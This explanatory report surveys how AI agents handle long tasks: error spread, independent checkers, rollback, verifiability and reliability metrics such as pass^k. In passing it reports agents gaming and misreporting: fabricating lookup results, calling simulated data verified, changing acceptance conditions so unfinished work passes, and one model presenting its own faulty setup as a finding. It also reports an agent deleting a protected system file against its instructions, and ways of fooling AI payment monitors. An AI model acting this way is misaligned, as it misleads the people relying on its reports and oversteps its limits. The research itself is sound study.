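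This looks like a serious gap if we compare an agent with an employee. Someone who has moved several payrolls has usually learned things that are hard to put into words, such as which records look suspicious. Notes can't easily capture this kind of skill, and as they accumulate, it gets harder to find the right one or fit them all into the context window. Agents may have repeated lemmas in the Fermat proof because they didn't know the lemmas already existed, although keeping every proof in a separate file also encouraged copying.

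But much of what people learn in a job can be written down, including file formats, past mistakes and a manager's preferences. Cursor's agents maintain a shared folder called the Field Guide, and the harness adds its index to every new agent's prompt. The folder is meant to record surprises so that the next agent doesn't have to rediscover them. Lin calls the results promising but gives no measurements. Written lessons also have practical advantages over changes to the weights, because people can read them, correct them and give them to a thousand agents at once.

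The Fermat agents finished an 11-day project with fixed weights, and at least once they saved a lot of time by reusing an earlier proof. So not every long task requires learning from experience. It probably matters more for work like running a shop, where it is harder to write down what makes someone good at the job. Project Vend improved between its two phases, but only after people replaced the model and rewrote its instructions.

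## Noticing and repairing mistakes during a run

A mistake in an agent's notes or earlier work can mislead it for the rest of a run unless something exposes it in time.

Wang and colleagues studied how such errors develop in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, most of which were answering research questions. For each run, they looked for the earliest error that contributed to the failure, then recorded how it spread, whether anything contradicted it and what the agents did about it. Claude, a language model, labeled the runs, and the paper doesn't report how closely its labels match those of people using the same protocol. In 88 runs that already had human labels, Claude placed the start of the error within one step of the human label 59% of the time. The systems are also older than today's, so the percentages are rough estimates.

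### How an error enters and spreads

The typical error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 42% of runs, the error was a wrong decision by an agent that had enough information, and in 26% an agent made something up, such as the result of a lookup it never did. Looking for the earliest relevant error favours early ones, but Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, got a similar result with a different definition. They marked the error that decided the outcome, whether or not it came first, and two people reviewed every failed run. Across 1,184 failed runs by coding agents, the median length was 27 steps and the deciding error came at a median of step 7. Visible signs of trouble typically appeared about ten steps later.

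In one of these runs, a command to enter the project's folder failed without an error message. The agent assumed it had worked and built an entire website in the wrong folder. The mistake happened at step 2, but the agent didn't discover it until step 23, when it tried to save the work to version control.

Errors also lead to more errors. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,518 human-labelled runs. In software engineering, 3% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40% of those that followed a wrong one. In command-line tasks, the figures were 5% and 58%. Difficult parts of a task probably explain some of the difference, since they can cause several mistakes in a row.

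*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces HORIZON, a benchmark that tests how agents perform as tasks get longer. The researchers extended tasks on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots by adding necessary steps or combining several tasks. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 usually coped with some extension and then failed abruptly. Their performance collapsed after very small extensions on web tasks but held up longer on database and operating-system tasks.

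A language model sorted HORIZON's failures into seven categories, and planning errors, memory limits and forgotten instructions made up a large share. An agent can "forget" an instruction that is still in its context window. In one example, an agent deleted a sensitive system file even though its prompt still told it not to modify such files. Keeping every rule in the prompt is therefore necessary, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow them. HORIZON and the study of 95 runs both suggest that many failures begin with a bad plan or decision, but only the latter examined whether the agents could have discovered the error in time.

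### Evidence that agents ignore

Agents could usually have noticed their mistakes before the run failed. In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure. In 60 of those 68 (88%), an agent received the evidence and did not act on it. Agents never mentioned the evidence in 41 of these 60 runs, and in the other 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

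Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a separate case, in which an agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and then waited 81 turns for Alex to reply. The agent could have caught the mistake from either the company directory, which now listed two people called Alex Turner, or the header of its own message, which showed that it had written to Mike Chen.

Agents are much better at noticing error messages than wrong content. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) introduced faults into the tools of six models over 1,920 trials. The models reported a problem in 91% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, and in 59% when it returned a plausible but wrong value. They also reported a problem in 27% of trials with no added fault. If that background rate was the same in all trials, the models detected only about 44% of the wrong values. Reasoning models noticed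 fewer faults than their non-reasoning counterparts. Telling the agent to check each result made no difference, though Kraishan tested this only on two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5.

A study of only failed runs will exaggerate how often agents ignore evidence, because it leaves out runs in which agents used the evidence and succeeded. Zhao and colleagues included 610 successful runs and found that agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of them. Visible error signals were about equally common in successful and failed runs, but agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of successful runs and 37% of failed ones. In failed runs, the researchers counted a response only if recovery still seemed possible at the time, which may explain part of the gap.

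### From noticing to repair

In 31% of the 95 failed runs, an agent or tool flagged a problem. Agents responded in 34 runs, usually by retrying or changing the plan, but no response fully removed the faulty information. Typically, the coordinating agent detected a loop and ordered a different action but kept the assumption that had caused the loop, so the loop returned in another form.

The researchers recorded only errors that contributed to a run's failure, so they excluded any error that the agents had completely repaired. This helps explain why no response succeeded. When the researchers compared their labels with the human ones, they found errors that agents had repaired before a different error caused the run to fail.

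Rahman and colleagues found that agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs after a first mistake, and never acknowledged the mistake in 38.5%. Agents that noticed more of their mistakes did not always solve more tasks. Agents doing software engineering overlooked 76% of their first mistakes in their own reasoning but solved 72% of their tasks. Agents doing command-line tasks usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19% of theirs. The researchers attribute the difference to the tests available in software engineering, which reveal a fault and then confirm the repair. They call these results directional, and the two sets of tasks may also differ in difficulty.

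Agents can also notice a problem but misdiagnose it. In Zhao and colleagues' data, agents repeatedly tried to repair the wrong problem in 24% of failed runs. These attempts accounted for 39% of the steps wasted after recovery had become unlikely. Successful recoveries took a median of five steps, compared with twelve for failed ones, so a long repair is a good reason to question the diagnosis.

### Checks that could catch the error

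For each of the 95 runs, Wang and colleagues also recorded which safeguards could have detected the error and reached the faulty information. The table applies the main ones to the payroll move. The percentages are judgements based on the run records, since nobody reran the agents with the safeguards in place.

| Safeguard | In the payroll move | Runs it could have reached |
|---|---|---|
| Independent checker | Another agent compares the new records with the originals | 74% |
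| Acceptance conditions fixed at the start | All 600 employees are present and both systems give the same net pay | 67% |
| Re-reading the real state | The agent counts the records in the new system instead of trusting its notes | 43% |
| Rule for stopping when stuck | After five identical attempts, the agent hands the problem over | 40% |
| Source for every stored fact | Each tax code has a link to the document it came from | 38% |
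| Human review | The payroll manager examines unusual changes in pay | 33% |

Acceptance conditions have to stay the same when the plan changes, or the agent can change them so that an unfinished job counts as finished. A checker can also use them to decide what to look for. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the beginnings of runs and predict whether each was already beyond recovery. It caught 18% of the unrecoverable runs when given only the task's name and 29% when also given the main requirements. The improvement is useful, but the model still missed most failures and rarely gave a warning in time.

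Three simple safeguards would have helped the agent looking for Alex Turner. A rule against changing the staff directory would have stopped the renaming, a check of the recipient would have caught the message to Mike Chen, and a limit on identical turns would have ended the wait.

### What LongHorizon-Harness gained

*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds several of these safeguards into a harness that divides the work among three roles. A manager keeps a record of the task's requirements and progress but can't access the computer. It chooses one subtask at a time and writes acceptance conditions for it. An executor, starting with an empty context window, carries out the subtask and reports back. An auditor, which also starts with an empty context window, then inspects the actual files, programs or screen but can't change them. The manager marks a requirement complete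 only if the auditor's evidence supports it. The cycle repeats up to 25 times.

| Benchmark | Model | Tasks completed without it | With it | Change in tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench (screen and command line) | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 51.8% | 80.7% | 2.3 times as many |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 69.7% | 77.2% | 24% fewer |
| OSWorld 2.0 (desktop work) | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 8.3% | 3.6 times as many output tokens |
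| OSWorld 2.0, 34 tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.6% | 35.3% | – |

The WeaveBench result is the most convincing of the large gains because both versions ran the same model in Claude Code. The number of completed tasks rose from 59 to 92 out of 114. The Terminal-Bench result shows that the harness can help without using more tokens. The OSWorld results are weaker evidence. With Qwen, completed tasks rose from three to nine out of 108, and the baseline came from the benchmark's makers, whose agent took one action at a time, while LongHorizon-Harness could switch between the screen and the command line.

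One WeaveBench task required evidence from Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic. Without the new harness, the agent noticed that a dialog box was not responding but kept returning to it for more than 400 steps. With the harness, the manager recorded the failed attempt and the evidence still missing, and later executors collected that evidence. The score rose from 0.59 to 0.92.

These comparisons don't show how much of the gain came from auditing, because the harness also introduced fresh contexts and a separate record of progress. The gains were smaller, and sometimes negative, on short analytical tasks. An auditor can reject a wrong calculation, but this doesn't help much if the model can't produce a correct one.

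### When the checker has the same blind spots

In the main experiments, the manager, executor and auditor all used the same model. The auditor's fresh context protects it from confusion that builds up over a long run, but not from the model's misconceptions. If the model misinterprets a tax code, the auditor can read the original document, misinterpret the code in the same way and approve the wrong entry.

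A checker should therefore be judged by the share of the worker's own mistakes it misses, which can be far higher than the share of mistakes it misses in general. Suppose the payroll agent enters three wrong tax codes. A checker that misses 10% of such mistakes will leave an average of 0.3 errors. If it shares the worker's misunderstanding and misses 60%, it will leave an average of 1.8.

Using a different model to check the work helps only if it makes different mistakes, and even then both models may rely on the same faulty document. Wang and colleagues cite a study of AI payment monitors in which every reliable way of fooling the monitors exploited evidence they shared. Counting independent sources was as safe as the best rule for counting the monitors' votes, and it blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the voting rule blocked 7.4%.

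Strong general models can also be poor at checking long runs. Rahman and colleagues asked six of them to find the first mistake in failed runs. The best result was 27% for software engineering and 32% for command-line tasks. When the models only had to say whether a software run had failed, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failures, but about two in five of the runs it flagged had not failed. Claude Opus 4.6 missed about two thirds of the failures.

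The researchers then trained a much smaller model, Scout, on labelled runs. Using Scout to choose among several finished attempts raised success from 82% to 90% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, but only from 76% to 78% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs. This method suits work that an agent can attempt several times in a test environment, unlike a real payroll move, which a company can't carry out several times to pick the best result.

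### Checkpoints and rollback

A checkpoint is a saved state that the agent can return to after a mistake. It has to include both the agent's context and its files. If the harness restores only the files, the context will still describe work that no longer exists, and if it restores only the context, the files will contain changes that the context doesn't record.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's context and files each time the model makes a decision. When the agent concludes that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a summary of what it has learned. The harness restores the context and files from that checkpoint, adds the summary to the prompt, and lets the agent continue. Rewinding can't undo effects outside the agent's workspace, such as a sent email.

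On 82 engineering tasks, rollback worked better than continuing from the current state or restarting with lessons from earlier attempts, with both GPT-5.4 and its smaller version. But after each failed submission, the test feedback identified the requirement the agent had failed to meet. The experiment therefore shows that rollback helps with repair once something has pointed out the fault. Similarly, in *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) found that agents operating a computer did better after a return to an ideal earlier state than after a simple reset, but a working agent would have to find that state itself.

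Rollback fails when the checkpoint contains the fault. Suppose the payroll plan wrongly assumes that everyone has a monthly salary, and the agent discovers bad payslips in the second week. If it returns to a checkpoint saved after it wrote the plan, it will convert the records wrongly again. Going back further would remove the plan along with all the good work based on it, and the same model could then write the same plan again.

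Rollback alone often seems not to be enough to fix a mistake. According to Wang and colleagues, restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have fixed the problem in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule for stopping, so the agents would have repeated it. In ten runs, the coordinating agent had given the others a garbled or different task, so those agents could not have recovered the original question by rolling back.

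Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, address this by returning the agent to the latest checkpoint at which the cause of the failure is absent, along with the lessons it has learned. Those lessons must not describe work erased by the rollback as if it still existed. For example, "some employees are paid every four weeks" remains true after the rollback, but "the sales department is finished" may no longer be. This method raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points. It still depends on a correct diagnosis, because an agent that wrongly blames the file format for the bad payslips will take the wrong lesson back.

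### Asking a person

Some faults can't be fixed from the available evidence. HORIZON gives the example of a request to list "churned users" that doesn't define "churned". The agent chose users who had not logged in for 30 days, but the organisation used another definition. An independent checker could confirm that the list matched the agent's definition without discovering that the definition was wrong. In such cases, the manager in LongHorizon-Harness can stop and ask the user. Asking before the work is done wastes much less effort than asking afterwards.

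Asking someone to look over the finished result is less reliable. Wang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which 36 people supervising a coding agent were confident but missed silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults. A payroll manager approving 600 payslips could easily do the same. A list of the employees whose net pay differs between the two systems, with the source of each tax code, would give the manager a better chance of finding the wrong code.

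## Work whose success cannot be checked quickly

The payroll manager can find a wrong tax code by comparing new payslips with those from the old system, which show what each employee should receive. Suppose that a year earlier the company had asked an agent which of four payroll suppliers to choose. The agent could write a confident recommendation in an afternoon, but nobody would know whether it was good until staff had used the new system for months. Even then, nobody would know how the other three would have done.

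The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took far more work than this recommendation would, but it suited agents better because Lean could check each piece immediately. Developers use quick, objective checks like these to train the model, and the harness can use them again during a run.

### Training on results that software can score

In reinforcement learning, the developer's software gives a model a problem, has it make many attempts, and scores each one. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make it more likely to do what it did in the high-scoring attempts. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts to fix a bug and three of them pass the project's tests. Training makes the model more likely to repeat the choices in those three attempts and less likely to repeat those in the other 13. Nobody has to read the attempts or know in advance how to fix the bug, so the developer can repeat the process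 on a huge number of problems.

Training an agent on the results of its work doesn't work for choosing a payroll supplier. The result would arrive a year late and would depend on much besides the agent's recommendation. The developer could have experts or another model grade the recommendations straight away, but training would then reward whatever looks good to the grader. Choosing a new research direction, an example from Newsroom America, has the same problem.

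Recent progress fits this explanation. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that progress had sped up on three measures, which are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Laboratories have deliberately targeted both fields, and software can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

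Being easy to check may not be enough for progress to speed up, however. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test in which models solve unusual machine learning problems without external tools. Software can score the answers, but recent training has not focused on working without tools. The data from before reasoning models cover only about a year, so the analysis may have missed an acceleration.

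### Trying again until the check passes

A checker is also useful after training. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of fixing a bug on each attempt. In ten independent attempts, it has about an 89% chance of fixing the bug at least once (1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89). If the project's tests reliably show whether a fix is correct, the agent can keep trying until they pass. Without the tests, it would have ten candidate fixes and no good way to choose between them.

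Real attempts aren't independent, so repetition helps less than this formula suggests. In METR's evaluations, agents usually passed or failed every run of the same task. But a failed test often comes with an error message, which can improve the next attempt.

The benefit also depends on how many wrong answers the checker accepts. The table assumes each attempt has a 20% chance of being right, the checker accepts every right answer, and the agent stops at the first answer the checker accepts.

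| Wrong answers that the checker accepts | Chance that the accepted answer is right |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1 in 10 | 71% |
| 1 in 2 | 33% |
| All of them | 20% |

Extra attempts make it more likely that the checker will accept something, but they don't make an accepted result more likely to be good. An agent that can make a thousand attempts at a supplier recommendation gains little if a plausible bad recommendation passes the check as easily as a good one.

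Even software tests check only part of what makes code good. METR found in March 2026 that many AI-written changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, would not be merged into the projects they were written for (*Progress Report*, 2026). A test can establish that a change fixes the bug, but the project's maintainers also need to be able to understand the change and build on it, which the tests don't measure.

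Mathematics varies in the same way. When OpenAI released a large collection of AI-written results in October 2026, many of the proofs came with computer-checked versions. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the next day the company revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. Readers can miss errors in an informal proof, even in a field where a computer could in principle check every step.

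### Unclear goals, priorities and knowing when to stop

The supplier recommendation is hard to check partly because the goal is unclear. "The best supplier" could mean the cheapest, the one least likely to pay people late, or the one the payroll staff already know how to use. The manager may not know how to rank these conflicting aims until they see a concrete proposal that forces a choice. An agent can ask what the manager means, but it first has to notice that the request has several reasonable meanings.

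The agent also has to decide what matters. It might compare the suppliers on sixty features and get every cell of the table right, but miss that one supplier can't handle four-weekly pay. A checker that examined the cells one by one would not catch the omission.

Finally, the agent has to decide when the work is good enough. A coding agent can stop when the tests pass, but a supplier comparison could reasonably take one hour or twenty. An agent that stops too early may miss the fact that should decide the choice of supplier, while continuing too long may produce a 90-page report in which that fact is hard to find.

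These problems waste more work as tasks get longer. After a poor choice of supplier at the start, an agent could do three weeks of accurate work on the wrong system. In the formula for compounding error, the share of mistakes that the agent repairs is likely to be low for mistakes of judgement, because no tool returns an error message when an agent works on the wrong thing.

### METR's tests of judgement

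Benchmarks usually leave out work whose success cannot be checked quickly, because having an expert grade every answer is slow and expensive. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that most benchmarks, like METR's original suite, use tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* similarly calls many of METR's tasks extremely unrealistic. As a result, benchmarks mostly measure the kind of work that training also favours.

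In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues at METR added tasks that need judgement and are relevant to automating AI research. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

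The first task is a good test of whether a model can choose what matters. To design a useful evaluation, a model has to find a question worth answering, predict how other models might cheat, and keep the cost reasonable. METR's researchers are well qualified to grade the results because designing evaluations is their job. But their standards may reflect METR's own needs, and a different organisation might have found some of the designs useful.

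The second task measures the ability to judge work rather than produce it. METR had used a similar task in September, when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten business days (METR, 2026). That task, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, uses a dataset of conceptual arguments that already have ratings. Poor results on such a task matter for harnesses that rely on a second agent to review the first, because a model that rates arguments poorly won't help much by auditing arguments written by another copy of itself.

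Models are nonetheless getting better at judgement. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This fits with the staff finding no design useful if a design can clear METR's bar and still not be one the staff would use. But grades this coarse can't show whether judgement is improving as fast as programming or only a tenth as fast. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

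METR (2026) assessed the two kinds of ability separately in its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. METR considered the model a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. It based this mainly on information from Anthropic and on the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible. Speedrun results can be checked with a timer and a quality score. METR was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research and development, but thought it unlikely.

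METR made these observations in September, using an early version of the model. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

### Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work

Epoch AI tested agents on its own employees' work. The researcher Anson Ho had earlier tried to automate parts of his own job, and AI failed every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger attempt, with regular tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to employees. Each task had a rubric, a list of requirements that the finished work had to meet.

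In October 2026, the two best of six models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues still count this as failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if an employee had submitted it.

An average of 65% can make models look much closer to replacing people than they are. If a task has ten requirements and a model has an independent 65% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all ten about 1% of the time. To meet all ten half the time, it would need about a 93% chance of meeting each one. Real requirements aren't independent, and the ones models fail may be the hardest. Hong and colleagues found, for example, that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could carry out.

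In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. This was a mistake of judgement rather than execution. The experiment ran and produced numbers, so software that checked only for a completed analysis would have accepted the result. A person who knew the experiment's purpose would probably have suspected the set-up first.

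In another task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart so crowded that its point was unclear, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. In general, models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples.

Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that models can do makes the test harder, so the average score in later rounds may understate progress.

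*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a test of six models, including the two newer ones in its title, which had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure that combines results from many benchmarks. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Epoch is a small research organisation with unusually high standards for charts and experiments, so the results may not apply to, say, an insurer's claims department. They are still good evidence that a model can score highest on benchmarks and produce work that an employer would send back.

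The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, applies a similar all-or-nothing standard to 240 real, paid freelance projects in 23 fields. According to a reader's comment on the article by Hong and colleagues, the best agent from the GPT-5 generation of models completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably, and GPT-5 completed 1.7%. About 46% of the failures involved work below a professional standard, and 36% involved incomplete or malformed files. These models are too old for the scores to describe agents in late 2026. The gap between 2.5% and Epoch's 65% also comes partly from the scoring, because Epoch gives credit for each requirement and the index gives none for a project that a client would refuse.

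### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can observe agents on a much larger amount of real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) measures how often agents complete tasks that the company's researchers delegate to them. According to The Rundown AI, the share they completed without anyone stepping in rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

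Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex inference coding tasks, according to a TechRadar report by Udinmwen (2026). Inference code runs a model after training, and engineers can test much of it automatically, so agents' success depends on more than how quickly their work can be checked. Watching a training run may be easier than changing a large, heavily optimised program, even if both take a person the same amount of time.

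METR's formula can turn these success rates into rough time horizons. The estimates in the last two rows of the table use a single length for all tasks in each group, 2.8 hours for the shorter group and 5.7 hours for the longer one. These are the midpoints of the two ranges on a logarithmic scale.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
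| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Estimated 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Estimated 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

By these estimates, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon grew by less than a third in seven months. The improvement was proportionally larger on longer tasks, so the curve of success rate against task length became flatter. An agent with a curve like this can sometimes do a full day's work and still fail one short task in five.

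The estimate for the 80% horizon is much less reliable than the other estimate because it extrapolates from tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes. If agents had completed 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the estimate would be 24 minutes instead of 16.

Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon gives comparable data on internal work. The ratios Naam calculates put Google's internal 80% horizon at about nine minutes, close to OpenAI's 12. The similarity is somewhat reassuring because the two companies have different models and staff.

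An agent that succeeds 46% of the time can still be very useful when a failure does little harm. OpenAI's researchers used a median of $2,400 worth of agent time per day in October, at the prices customers pay. A survey asked 101 people how large a part of their team they would give up, hypothetically, to have the best agents for three months, and the median answer was 40%. A researcher can start several agents and discard the failures, as long as checking the results takes less time than doing the work.

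In interviews, the researchers still criticised the agents' judgement, complaining of "AI slop", and said that people had come up with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But they also said that Codex had helped produce important insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in coming up with ideas.

OpenAI had described a similar division of labour two months earlier, in a September report also titled *Research acceleration* (2026). The company announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. "Can" need not mean "can reliably" here, since the October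 success rates show that agents failed about two thirds of the tasks that would take a person only four to eight hours.

### Whether benchmarks exaggerate what agents can do

Naam argues that the internal data contradict the most influential charts of AI progress. Benchmarks favour tasks that software can mark as passed or failed. Real work is messier, so forecasts based on benchmarks overestimate the length of the tasks agents can do. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than forecast.

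The gap depends on the comparison. Naam's extrapolation of 26.7 hours for the best models at the start of September is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. When Naam compares estimates for the same models, the ratio falls to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. The ratios are 111 and 114 for the original AI 2027 scenario, a well-known forecast of very rapid progress. The ratios of 33 and 41 most fairly test whether benchmarks exaggerate a given model's ability, because the larger ones also include differences between models or errors in a forecast.

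For these ratios, Naam relies on METR horizons estimated from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, rather than horizons METR measured, and critics have replied that the index may not be the right measure. METR's own horizons are also uncertain. If a systematic error in the human times makes the benchmark figures too high by a factor of 2.3, as ErnestScribbler calculated, the ratio for OpenAI falls from 33 to about 14.

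Critics also point out that some delegated tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to make a wrong idea work, or to find a fault without access to the right logs. These tasks still count as failures, which especially lowers the 80% horizon. If 15% of tasks are impossible at every length, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Excluding the impossible tasks would raise the rough estimate for October from 16 minutes to about 34. They could therefore explain a factor of two, but explaining a factor of 33 would require a far larger share of them.

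Differences in who was timed could matter more. METR times experts who are new to the project, and a task that takes an OpenAI researcher two hours might take a newcomer a day or longer. In METR's original paper, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers of METR's own software on a small set of real issues. A similar difference at OpenAI would account for much of the gap.

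In that case, METR's measurements and OpenAI's could both be right, but Naam's warning would still apply to anyone who uses the charts to plan work. A manager usually measures a task's length by how long the current team takes. A METR horizon of several hours may correspond to less than an hour of that team's time, even before allowing for unclear goals and results that nobody can check quickly.

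Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic because the company has not published comparable figures. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% six months earlier. But "led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Claude also produced some of the ratings. OpenAI's figures count tasks completed without intervention, so the two companies' figures can't be compared. METR has seen more of Anthropic's evidence than the public has, but Anthropic redacted much of what METR found most informative. The reply may be right, but outsiders can't currently test it.

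The claim about slow growth is harder to assess, because people delegate different tasks as agents improve. Suppose an agent's success rate rises from 30% to 60% on routine tasks and from 5% to 20% on difficult ones. If difficult tasks remain a fifth of the work, the company's overall success rate rises from 25% to 52%. But if researchers respond to the better agent by giving it more difficult tasks, until these are three fifths of the work, the overall rate rises only to 36%. That is an increase of less than half, even though the agent's success rate at least doubled on both kinds of task.

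The bias can also go the other way. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate, which would raise the success rate without any improvement in the agents. Both changes probably happened, and their effects can't be separated using the overall percentages.

Earlier results from METR give some reason to doubt that agents' progress on messy work is falling further behind their progress on tidier work. Kwa and colleagues divided METR's original tasks into tidier and messier ones. Agents did worse on the messier tasks, but their success improved at a similar rate on both. That finding is from early 2025, before much of the recent training on checkable work, and even the messier tasks were scored automatically. OpenAI could produce stronger evidence by keeping a sample of the tasks its researchers delegated in March, including the failures,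 and giving them to each new model.

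## Reliability over repeated runs

Average success rates, like those OpenAI and METR publish, don't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each run or on different ones. That difference determines which safeguards the agent needs.

Suppose the online shop tests two refund agents, and both write a correct draft in 90% of runs. The first always fails when the customer paid with a gift card, which happens in 10% of requests, and gets everything else right. The second fails at random in 10% of runs. With a rule that sends gift-card requests to the clerk, the first agent can safely handle the rest unchecked. No such rule would help with the second agent's random failures, so the clerk would have to check all of its drafts. A second attempt would correct 90% of those failures if something detected them, but it would never help the first agent with gift cards.

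### pass@k and pass^k

Two measures tell these agents apart. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent has a chance p of completing a task, and its runs are independent, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

With k = 1, both are simply the success rate. With k = 8, the two refund agents look very different.

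| Refund agent | One run | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails on gift cards | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Fails at random | 90% | Over 99.99% | 43% |

pass@k is the right measure for a programmer who can run eight attempts and keep one that passes good tests. pass^k is the right one for a shop that sends every reply, because each customer gets only one.

In practice, p is unknown, so evaluators estimate both measures from n runs of each task, of which c succeed:

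pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose an agent attempts a task ten times and succeeds nine times. There are C(10, 8) = 45 ways to choose eight of the ten runs, and nine of them leave out the failed run. So pass^8, the estimated chance that all eight runs succeed, is 9/45, or 20%. Every choice of eight includes a success, so pass@8, the estimated chance that at least one of eight runs succeeds, is 100%.

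| Successes in ten runs | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 100% | 20% |
| 8 | 100% | 2% |
| 5 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 80% | 0% |

The evaluator then averages the results over all tasks. Averaging before raising to the eighth power would give both refund agents 43%, which is wrong for the one that fails only on gift cards.

Over many ten-run tests, an agent with a true success rate of 90% gets scores that average 0.9^8, or 43%. It scores only 20% when it succeeds nine times and 100% when it succeeds all ten times. Raising the observed success rate to the eighth power, known as a plug-in estimate, would give an average of about 55%, which is too high.

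*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested models on 507 business tasks, with 20 runs per task. GPT-5.2 passed all 20 runs on 44 tasks, or 8.7%. The paper's plug-in estimate of pass^20 is higher, at 11.75%, because a task passed 19 times out of 20 still gets partial credit.

### τ-bench, where pass^k began

pass^k comes from τ-bench (tau-bench), a 2024 test in which agents deal with simulated customers, look up records and carry out actions such as refunds and booking changes. Its tasks had serious flaws. Other researchers found errors in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks, and an agent can't reliably pass a task whose answer key is wrong.

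The benchmark is still in use in newer versions. Barres, who works on it, dates τ²-Bench to June 2025 and τ³-Bench to March 2026. Sierra, the company that develops it, says τ³-Bench adds voice conversations, tasks that require searching a company's documents, and corrections to older tasks. The additions were much harder for the models of the time. Sierra reported about 63 percentage points of room for improvement on a single try in a banking test that included Claude Opus 4.7. *τ-Voice* found that GPT-5 completed 85% of 278 tasks in text, while voice agents completed 31% to 51% in clean audio conditions.

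### How consistent current agents are

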